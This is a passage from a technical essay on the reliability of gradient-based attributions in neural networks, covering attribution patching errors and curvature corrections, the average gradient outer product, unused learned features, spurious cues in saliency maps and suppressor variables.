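Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the component's values. The first term measures how much the output curves in the direction of the patch at the original value. The remainder $\Phi$ covers any change in that curvature between the original and patched values, and for a smooth function it shrinks with the cube of the patch size.

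One can compute the curvature part without carrying out the patch and add it to the gradient's estimate. In the attention example, it is −0.08, which moves the prediction from −0.02 to −0.10. The true change is −0.88, so almost all of the gradient's error is remainder. For large patches, Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. With five steps, the prediction in the example becomes −0.92.

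They tested this on attention heads in models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, using three tasks. One was the name-completion task already described for GPT-2. In another, the model reads that a war lasted from a certain year "to the year 17" and has to continue with a later one. The third was completing a factual statement. For each of fourteen combinations of model and task, they took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of the measured effects:

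| Task | Models | Error of the gradient | Error after the five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Later year | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (three models) |
| Fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The lowest figure, 7 percent, deserves less weight than the rest. It comes from Gemma-2-2B on the year task, which requires a two-digit number to be one token, and Zhang and Wang note that Gemma splits such numbers into two tokens.

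The gradient probably doesn't account for all of the 69 percent error. For a single head, averaging the gradient along the path of the patch gives the exact effect if there are enough steps. With ten steps, this method still left errors of 32 to 64 percent on the three smaller models that completed facts. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it left an error of 17.3 percent with ten steps and 18.5 percent with thirty-five. If curvature were the only problem, the extra steps should have reduced the error. Perhaps the estimates and the reference measurements weren't for exactly the same patch.

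Errors were also much smaller outside the top five. Over all heads, the median relative error was between 4 and 7 percent in four models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-2B. It was higher for larger units, at 42 to 45 percent for the entire residual stream at a position and 46 percent for the output of a whole layer of neurons. For smaller units, about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher. This is roughly what one would expect if the function is nearly linear over the change made by a small patch but not over the change made by a large one.

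### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang's main conclusion is that the curvature comes mostly from the network downstream of the component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of each neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

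For attention heads, the gradient's error comes from later in the network almost by construction, because the researchers took each head's value just before a linear step. For neurons, most of the error seems to come from the activation function itself. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the output as patching it just after, and the downstream network is identical in both cases. Yet the gradient's median error was 35 percent before the function and 4 percent after it in Pythia-410M, and 35 and 6 percent in Pythia-2.8B.

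The comparison of curvatures may also be unfair to the local correction. Zhang and Wang write that correction as $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$ for an activation function $f$ with input $z$. The chain rule also requires multiplying by the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's value, and without that factor the size of the correction means little.

Kramár and colleagues used neurons' values after the activation function because the output is closer to linear in those values. The choice of output measure makes less difference. In one layer of Pythia-410M, using the raw logit instead of the log-probability lowered the error only from 41 to 33 percent.

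### Which estimates to distrust

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate it would correct. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while at 1 the correction is as large as the estimate itself. The saturated attention weight has a score of about 4. The score would therefore flag it, even though a one-step correction hardly repairs it.

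On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. About 16 percent of all estimates were that bad, but the cut-off flagged 40 percent, so only 36 percent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score is good enough for deciding which estimates to check again, but not for declaring one wrong. It performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components that the patch changed least.

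The score can miss errors where the function is exactly flat. A ReLU with an input of −1 has zero slope and zero curvature, so the correction adds nothing, even if the patch raises the input to 2. By convention, Zhang and Wang count a component with a zero estimate as flagged.

Computing the correction quickly also requires doing it for all components at once, which takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. Each component's result then contains its own curvature plus terms for its interactions with every other component. Separating these terms takes one computation per component, and with that much computation one could run activation patching instead and get the exact answer.

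#### One misjudged head

On the name task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a measured effect of 0.765, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. The gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by this estimate would have missed it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the cut-off. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, about half the measured effect, and the head's rank to 12th.

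The gradient also did well on the same task. Its top 20 contained 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, missing only head 11. Over all 144 heads, the gradient put roughly 78 percent of pairs in the right order (a Kendall correlation of 0.57), and the correction didn't improve on that. The correction changed a few places in the ranking near the cut-off, where a researcher decides which heads belong to the circuit.

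However, GPT-2's name task is a favourable case. On the year task, the gradient identified 70 percent of the top five heads in the same model but only 49 percent of the top 20. On fact completion, it identified 31 percent of the top five in Pythia-410M and about 47 percent in Gemma-2-2B, so a circuit built from those rankings would have left out most of the important heads.

### Scores on a circuit benchmark

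Researchers usually want a whole circuit rather than a list of effects, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark directly tests how well a method finds one. It keeps only the connections that the method scores highest, runs the model with the rest patched, and repeats this for circuits of different sizes. It then computes two scores. The first measures how much of the model's performance the circuits recover, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer. The second measures how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, so lower is better.

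Zhang and Wang compared plain gradients with gradients averaged along a path from one input to the other, and with their own five-step correction. Each cell gives recovery first and distance second:

| Model and task | Plain gradient | Path-averaged | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
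| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, school science | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Path-averaging recovered more performance than the plain gradient in all six settings. In every Gemma setting, however, its circuits behaved less like the full model than the plain gradient's did, so the plain gradient is the better choice there if the aim is to match the model's behaviour rather than to answer well. The five-step correction was the best of the three on both scores in every setting except Gemma's name task.

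This comparison did not include the method of Edin and colleagues, which softens the softmax in the backward pass and had previously done well on circuit benchmarks. Zhang and Wang did test it on single heads, where it was worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the top five heads, it raised the error from 18 to 55 percent in GPT-2 on the name task and from 61 to 90 percent in Gemma-2-9B on the facts task.

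The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns joint effects and the other individual effects. Suppose either of two components is enough for an output of 1. A method that gives each of them 0.5 is right about their joint effect, but it overstates each individual effect by 0.5, since removing one component alone changes nothing. Edin and colleagues designed their method for joint effects, which matter when most of a network is cut away, as in a circuit benchmark. Activation patching of a single head measures an individual effect, so the extra credit is an error by that standard.

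Even for single heads, the results depend on which heads are counted. In a smaller comparison over all the heads of Pythia-410M, Edin and colleagues' method lowered the error from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, AtP\* lowered it to 2.9 percent, and the one-step curvature correction lowered it to 1.0 percent.

### Errors that recur

These errors are largely systematic, so averaging over many texts won't eliminate them. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. Components with inaccurate gradient estimates on one set of prompts also had inaccurate estimates on another, generally in the same direction.

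On a single prompt, the errors for many different neurons also tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small representative sample of neurons, measure the median error of their estimates, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. It also helped in Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1 percent of a layer's neurons.

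Some tasks require checking far more gradient estimates than others. Each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. To bring the total error below 1 percent of the total effect by checking only the largest estimates, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for completing names, and 5,664 for completing facts. Gradient estimates also performed worst on factual completion in Zhang and Wang's tests.

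For effects averaged over a dataset, subtracting each attention head's typical error, estimated from earlier prompts, removed 75 to 79 percent of the error on factual completion in two Qwen models. This required no measurements on the new prompts. On the name task, the same correction made the averages 52 percent worse for one of the two models, probably because it was based on an unrepresentative sample of large estimates. So the errors often recur, but a correction learned on some prompts isn't safe to apply to others without checking.

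### Smaller errors, and a model where the estimate fails

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), a paper mainly about a different kind of patching, reports much closer agreement. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the entire state at one position and averaged the effect over many pairs of texts. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, a gradient-based estimate for the last state before the output was typically within 0.05 to 3.8 percent of the true average, depending on the model.

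That estimate took the gradient halfway between the two states, whereas attribution patching takes it at the start. In most of their tests, every pair of texts appeared in both directions, so averaging the starting gradients meant averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path. This is the trapezoid rule for approximating an integral, while using the halfway gradient is the midpoint rule. For a gently curving function, the trapezoid rule's error is about twice as large as the midpoint rule's and has the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz found opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, with a median error ratio close to the predicted value. The error at the last state therefore behaves like the result of mild, smooth curvature rather than the sudden flattening seen in saturated attention.

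Deeper inside six small models, the halfway gradient was still typically accurate to within a few percent, and it was closer than the starting gradient at 79 to 86 percent of the places tested. It would also give a good estimate in the attention example, where the slope at a score of 2 predicts a change of −0.84. But it makes little sense as a replacement for attribution patching, because it needs a separate run for each place, and one run is enough to do the patch itself.

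These errors are much smaller than those Zhang and Wang report, but the tests are different. Tanyel and Ayvaz report averages in which positive and negative errors on individual pairs can cancel out. Their pairs were also mostly close matches with a word or two changed, while Zhang and Wang often swapped in a random token, which may push a component further from its original value.

Most of this evidence comes from short, controlled texts. Zhang and Wang mainly changed one token at a time and tested models of up to 9 billion parameters. When they swapped whole names, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, their correction still removed more than half of the error in two small models. None of these papers tested a model near the size of today's largest.

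Gradient estimates that match measured effects in one kind of model may not match them in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed a direction in the instruction, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the measured effect was negative. For the other changes, the estimates followed the measurements reasonably well in the early layers and fell increasingly short in the later ones.

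## Features a network has learned but the output does not show

A network can learn features that have no effect on the output, either for the inputs under study or for any input. When a gradient estimate and activation patching disagree, the patching result is the one to rely on, but both give zero for these features. Finding them requires examining the weights, the values inside the network, or different inputs.

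### The average gradient outer product

The strongest evidence that gradients record what a network learns comes from the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For $n$ data points it is the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^{\top}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the derivatives with respect to features $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entries are therefore the average squared derivatives that appear in the Poincaré bound.

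Take $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is $(b, a)$, and both parts average to zero, so the average gradient suggests that neither feature matters. The outer product doesn't have this problem:

$$\mathbb{E}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries add information about combinations of features. The sum $a + b$ has the gradient $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so its AGOP has the same diagonal as the product's, but its off-diagonal entries are also 1. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that $z^\top G z$, where $G$ is the AGOP, is the average squared slope of the output in the direction $z$. For $z = (1, -1)$, which raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, this is 2 for the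 product and 0 for the sum.

A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, $W$. In the product $W^\top W$, the diagonal entry for a feature is the sum of the squares of the weights attached to it. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that $W^\top W$ is proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), so that the AGOP matches what the network has stored. They proposed that the same holds at later layers when the gradients are taken with respect to each layer's input. They called this the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess about the form of a solution.

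The match was very close in some networks. For four tasks using celebrity photographs, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 (detecting neckties) to 0.998 (detecting smiles). Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that training starts from small weights.

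The AGOP also revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted. One network detected lipstick with 90.8 percent accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test photograph the same person's lips, accuracy fell by 3.7 percent. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2 percent, to slightly above chance.

### Where weights and gradients part

The chain rule explains why the two matrices resemble each other. Let $u = Wx$ be the values that the first layer computes, and let $Q$ be the average gradient outer product with respect to $u$. Then

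$$G = W^\top Q\, W.$$

If $Q$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz holds exactly. A feature with no weights has no gradient, whatever $Q$ is. But a feature with large weights can have a small or zero gradient if $Q$ is small in the relevant directions. In the two-cluster example, the weights are non-zero but the gradient is zero at every data point.

Tansley and colleagues proved a version of the ansatz for linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ weight matrices with no ReLUs in between. With two layers, $G = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1$. If the starting weights satisfy $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1 W_1^\top$, training in very small steps preserves this balance, so $G$ equals $(W_1^\top W_1)^2$. With $L$ layers, the same argument gives

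$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}.$$

With unbalanced starting weights, the relation still holds in the limit if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The proof is of limited help here, though, because a linear network has the same gradient at every input and so can't saturate. Their experiments also show that a high similarity is easier to get than it sounds. In one network with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two sides was already 0.915 before training, and it rose to 1.000. (Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero in their tabular tests to reduce the influence of the initial weights.)

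A single pair of ReLUs is enough to break the relation. The function $\text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b)$ needs only two hidden units, one per feature, so $W^\top W$ has zeros off the diagonal. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, each derivative is 1 in half the cases, and both are 1 in a quarter of them:

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

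No positive power of $G$ removes its off-diagonal entries, so the ansatz fails for every exponent, although the cosine similarity is still 0.89. Tansley and colleagues repair the example by adding a third hidden unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$ and has an output weight of zero. This makes $W^\top W$ exactly proportional to $G$. The outputs and gradients are unchanged at every input, but the network now contains a unit that responds to the sum of the features. Both networks have the same AGOP, because it depends only on the function a network computes.

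*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from the failure of exact power laws and studies a weaker property, whether the weights and the AGOP share their main directions. The two can share these directions and still differ greatly in how much of their total lies in each. In the networks of *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), 83 to 90 percent of the AGOP lay in the directions relevant to the task, compared with 29 to 50 percent of the squared weights. The squared weights were therefore not proportional to the AGOP, but the paper didn't test other powers.

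#### An equation for the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the condition that holds when training has converged. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights to the average error. At convergence, the pull of this penalty on each weight, $\lambda W$, exactly balances the pull of the data. Multiplying both sides by $W^\top$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

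$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell_p}{\partial h}\, h_p^{\top},$$

where $h_p$ is the layer's input for training example $p$ and $\ell_p$ is the error on that example. The diagonal is gradient times input, averaged over the training set, with the error in place of the output and the sign reversed. In other words, a feature keeps its weights only if amplifying it a little would still reduce the average error.

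In five-layer networks trained on digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did once training had converged, but it matched them poorly for most of training before that. In practice the two are often interchangeable. Recursive feature machines fit a simple predictor, use its AGOP to reweight the input features, and repeat. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among their uses. On 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues averaged 85.1 percent accuracy with the AGOP, 85.2 percent with their own matrix, and 83.7 percent without reweighting.

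They also built a case where the AGOP differs sharply from the learned weights. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. All but one in 100,000 inputs are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and in the rest each feature is 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common input, the derivatives with respect to $x_3$ and $x_4$ are zero because each is multiplied by the other. The average squared derivative is therefore about 0.0004 for $x_1$ and 0.000017 for $x_3$, although the second product has a coefficient fifty times as large. Most of the trained network's weight was on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The weights had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with the AGOP and of 0.994 with the new formula. Few real datasets are this lopsided, but a network may well learn a feature that matters only for rare inputs, and an average over typical inputs will then understate that feature.

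The theorem also limits how much weights and gradients can differ. If a feature's gradient is zero on every training example, nothing counteracts the decay of its weights, so they must be zero at exact convergence. The two-cluster network therefore could not stay as it is if training with weight decay continued indefinitely. But the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ is usually small (0.0001 in these experiments), so a tiny gradient can maintain a large weight, and most training stops well before exact convergence.

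### Features the output layer ignores

Suppose a hidden layer has two units, $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$, and the output is $1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$. The gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is zero at every input, and removing $b$ doesn't change the output, whether or not $a$ has already been removed. These results are correct, because the output doesn't depend on $b$. But the network still computes $b$, and changing the output weights to 0 and 1 would make $b$ the output.

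Researchers have carried out this kind of change on trained networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on data with a misleading cue, that is, something that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. The researchers then discarded the output layer and fitted a new one on a small set in which every combination of class and cue was equally common. All the earlier layers stayed fixed. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination rose in all four of their benchmarks, at some cost to the average:

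| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

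The earlier layers must already have held the information that the new output layer used, and the old output layer used it too. On a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in every training image, a network got only 38.4 percent right in its worst group. The same network reached 94 percent on images of birds against plain grey, with no retraining, compared with 95.5 percent for a network trained only on such images. The old output layer was therefore using the bird, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits were roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background, so a gradient would probably have shown both. These networks were first trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there.

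Their experiment with two-part images is closer to the two-unit example. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the class was determined by a harder image in the bottom half, which showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit also matched the class in every training image, the networks relied on it so heavily that they got 0 percent right in the worst group of mismatched images. A new output layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed vehicles. The 0 percent shows that the top digit always outweighed the bottom half in that group, though the old output layer may still have given the bottom half some weight.

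Radhakrishnan and colleagues had trained a network on a similar pairing of digits and photographs, and its AGOP was concentrated on the digits. A map like that doesn't show whether the network has barely learned about the photographs or has learned about them but makes little use of them, as with the clothing.

Later work supports the finding but makes retraining look less remarkable. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the output layer helps only when the new data are better balanced than the original training data. The retrained layer then does about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance. The improvement therefore comes from the balanced data, but the comparison suggests that the earlier layers lost little by learning from unbalanced data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient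 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, in tests on medical data, retrained networks could still be misled by spurious cues.

Refitting the output layer can't add features that the earlier layers haven't learned. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet classified it by shape 21 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34 percent by refitting the output layer on images with altered textures, whereas a network trained entirely on such images reached 81 percent.

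The output may come to favour the cue partly because the cue's influence grows quickly. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the cue's contribution to the logits grew much faster than that of the class-defining features and dominated the output early in training.

#### What a probe can establish

Fitting a new output layer to a network's fixed internal values is a form of probing. A successful probe shows that the values contain some information, but not that the network learned it. The pixels of a photograph already contain everything needed to tell a coat from a dress, and even an untrained layer may preserve much of that information. A probe's accuracy therefore has to be compared with a baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues checked theirs against an additional baseline before concluding that the networks had learned about the bottom half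 of the images.

Only an intervention can show whether the network also uses the information. In the two-unit layer, a probe would recover $b$ perfectly, but ablating $h_2$ would not change the output. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in Gemma was a milder case, since much of what it detected had little effect on the model's answers.

### Cues missing from the explained inputs

A network can also respond strongly to something that happens to be absent from every input under study. Suppose a network estimates age from X-rays of hands and computes

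$$f = b + 10\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.5),$$

where $b$ is the evidence from the bones and $t$ measures how closely some part of the image resembles a hospital's tag. On an image without a tag, $t$ is 0, its gradient is 0, and setting it to 0 changes nothing. On a tagged image, $t$ is 1 and adds 5 to the output. However many untagged images one explains, the tag will never show up.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious cue to someone who didn't suspect it. Working with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They kept the networks that predicted that class more than 85 percent of the time when the cue was added to other images, and compared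 them with networks that did so less than 10 percent of the time.

They scored the resemblance between pairs of saliency maps with a standard measure of image similarity, on which 1 means identical and, by their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. For plain gradients and the hospital tag, the averages were:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: map of a network that relies on the tag, against the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
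| Tagged image: map of a network that ignores the tag, against the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Untagged image: maps of the two networks against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they highlighted it almost as much in networks that ignored it. For dogs, they highlighted it slightly more in the networks that ignored it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

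The untagged images are the real test of whether the methods can reveal a cue the user does not suspect. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that very similar maps from the two networks would give a user no cause for concern, and concluded that the methods fail when the cue is unknown. But for plain gradients the maps were only weakly similar, which fits poorly with that conclusion. The tag may not have caused the difference, since any two networks trained separately will produce somewhat different maps. Comparing two networks that both ignored the tag would have helped show whether it did.

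Their experiment with people is more informative. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about misleading cues, participants who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, gave the defective network a median rating of 3 and the sound one a median of 4. Participants who saw no explanations gave both a median of 4. The maps therefore lowered people's confidence in the defective network, but not enough for them to reject it. Even with a warning, the SmoothGrad group's median for the defective network was 3. It fell to 2 only among participants who were warned and who saw results from a method that measures how much a network relies on concepts chosen by the user.

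#### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is in the maps even if people can't see it. They criticised the similarity measure because, in a simulation with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching the cue's location, while perfect maps scored 1.000.

In their own test, the researchers used a classifier instead of a human viewer. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and added noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart from maps made with integrated gradients, using 70 networks of each type, and tested it on the other 60. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one set of simple images and 99 to 100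 percent on another.

It often succeeded even on images with no cue. On the first set, it was right 84 to 90 percent of the time for images of the class that the cue had accompanied in training, but only 59 to 69 percent of the time for images of the other classes, where the cue should have been least relevant. On the second set, it was right at least 98 percent of the time for images of those other classes. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in these maps that a person could use. They suggest that learning a cue can change how a network processes unrelated images. For example, a network that can rely on a stripe may learn less about shapes.

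This shows that the maps contain traces of the cue, but not that someone could use them to discover an unknown cue. The classifier had trained on dozens of networks with the same cue and the correct labels, which an engineer inspecting a single network wouldn't have. The images were also much simpler than X-rays.

In the lipstick network, the gradients did expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. But every photograph of a face includes the eyes, so the researchers could confirm the shortcut by replacing something already in the images, without having to guess what to add.

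### Should an explanation include unused knowledge?

An explanation of a single prediction need not list features that the network has learned but did not use. If a lender's model encodes an applicant's postcode in a unit with an output weight of zero, the postcode did not affect the decision, and telling the applicant otherwise would be misleading. This differs from saturation, where the gradient is zero even though the feature contributed to the output.

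The reply doesn't help someone who uses the same explanation to draw conclusions about the whole model. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the lender's model has learned nothing about postcodes. If the lender later refits the output layer for another purpose, the postcode could start to affect decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues needed only minutes on a single GPU for this kind of refitting, even with networks trained on ImageNet.

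The hospital tag is a more pressing case because it can matter even if nobody alters the network. An explanation of an untagged X-ray can correctly leave out the tag, but the next patient's X-ray may have one. To find out beforehand whether the network uses the tag, a tester has to run it on tagged images, which requires either suspecting the tag or having data from a hospital that uses it.

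## Large gradients on features that matter little

A feature can also have a large gradient but matter little. The simplest cause is scale. Suppose $f = 10a + b$, where $a$ varies by about 0.01 across the data and $b$ by about 5. The derivative with respect to $a$ is ten times larger, but the usual variation in $a$ changes the output by only about 0.1, compared with about 5 for $b$. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's typical variation corrects the ranking.

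A pixel that is 0 in every training image is an extreme case. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so the weights attached to this pixel keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. The pixel can then look bright on a saliency map even though it never varied during training.

### Features that cancel noise

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of suppressor variables. These are features that carry no information about the answer but help a model clean up a feature that does. Suppose the answer is a signal of either 1 or −1, and the model receives

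$$a = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad b = \text{noise}.$$

The model $f = a - b$ recovers the signal exactly. Its gradient is 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so a saliency map ranks them equally, although $b$ alone contains no information about the signal. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, then $a$ has a standard deviation of 2.24, and $b$ still scores almost as high as $a$ after the gradients are scaled by the features' standard deviations.

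Stefan Haufe and colleagues used examples like this in 2014 to warn against treating a linear model's weights as measures of importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a medical example. A model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also use a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted might conclude that the disease affects both.

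The gradient does describe the model correctly, though. Replacing $b$ with zero would make the sign of $f$ match the answer only 69 percent of the time instead of always. So the model uses $b$ even though $b$ is uninformative about the answer, and a single score can report only one of these facts. An engineer worried about a broken sensor needs to know whether the model uses $b$, while a scientist looking for signs of a disease needs to know whether $b$ is informative about the answer.

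Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that popular methods give a suppressor. In their model, the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier's weight on the suppressor is then $c\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on the informative feature, with the opposite sign. This ratio can exceed 2. Integrated gradients, SHAP and permutation importance also give the suppressor a non-zero score, so methods that make larger changes to the features have the same problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found in experiments that many methods do poorly when suppressors are present.

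The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use correlations in the training data. The simplest scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For $f = a - b$, the output is the signal, whose covariance is 1 with $a$ and 0 with $b$.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the answer. This is too strict in general, as the earlier example of the two coins showed. They leave such interactions to later work, and Gjølbye and colleagues took them up. Their label depends on whether two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign, and the model receives

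$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The derivative of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $(x_1 - x_3) - (x_2 + x_3) = s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero. The paper's method, PatternLocal, approximates the classifier linearly at one input and then scores each feature by its covariance with that approximation, which gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

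That zero depends on using covariances from the whole dataset. PatternLocal gives more weight to cases near the input. Within a small enough neighbourhood, the data spread out about equally in every direction, so the scores become proportional to the gradient again. In Gjølbye and colleagues' tests on synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal still assigned less importance to irrelevant features than the alternatives did.

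Suppressors also complicate audits. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a high attribution score on a protected attribute may not mean that the model predicts from it, because the model may only be removing its influence from other features. For example, a lender's model might compare an applicant's savings with what is usual at that age. Two applicants who differ only in age would then get different scores, so the derivative with respect to age is nonzero, even though age alone may not predict who repays.

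### Adding the same amount to every logit

A suppressor at least affects the prediction. The logit shifts that Srinivas and Fleuret described can give a large gradient to a feature that affects no prediction at all. Take two classes with logits $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = -x_1$, and add $100x_2$ to both:

$$z_1 = x_1 + 100x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1 + 100x_2.$$

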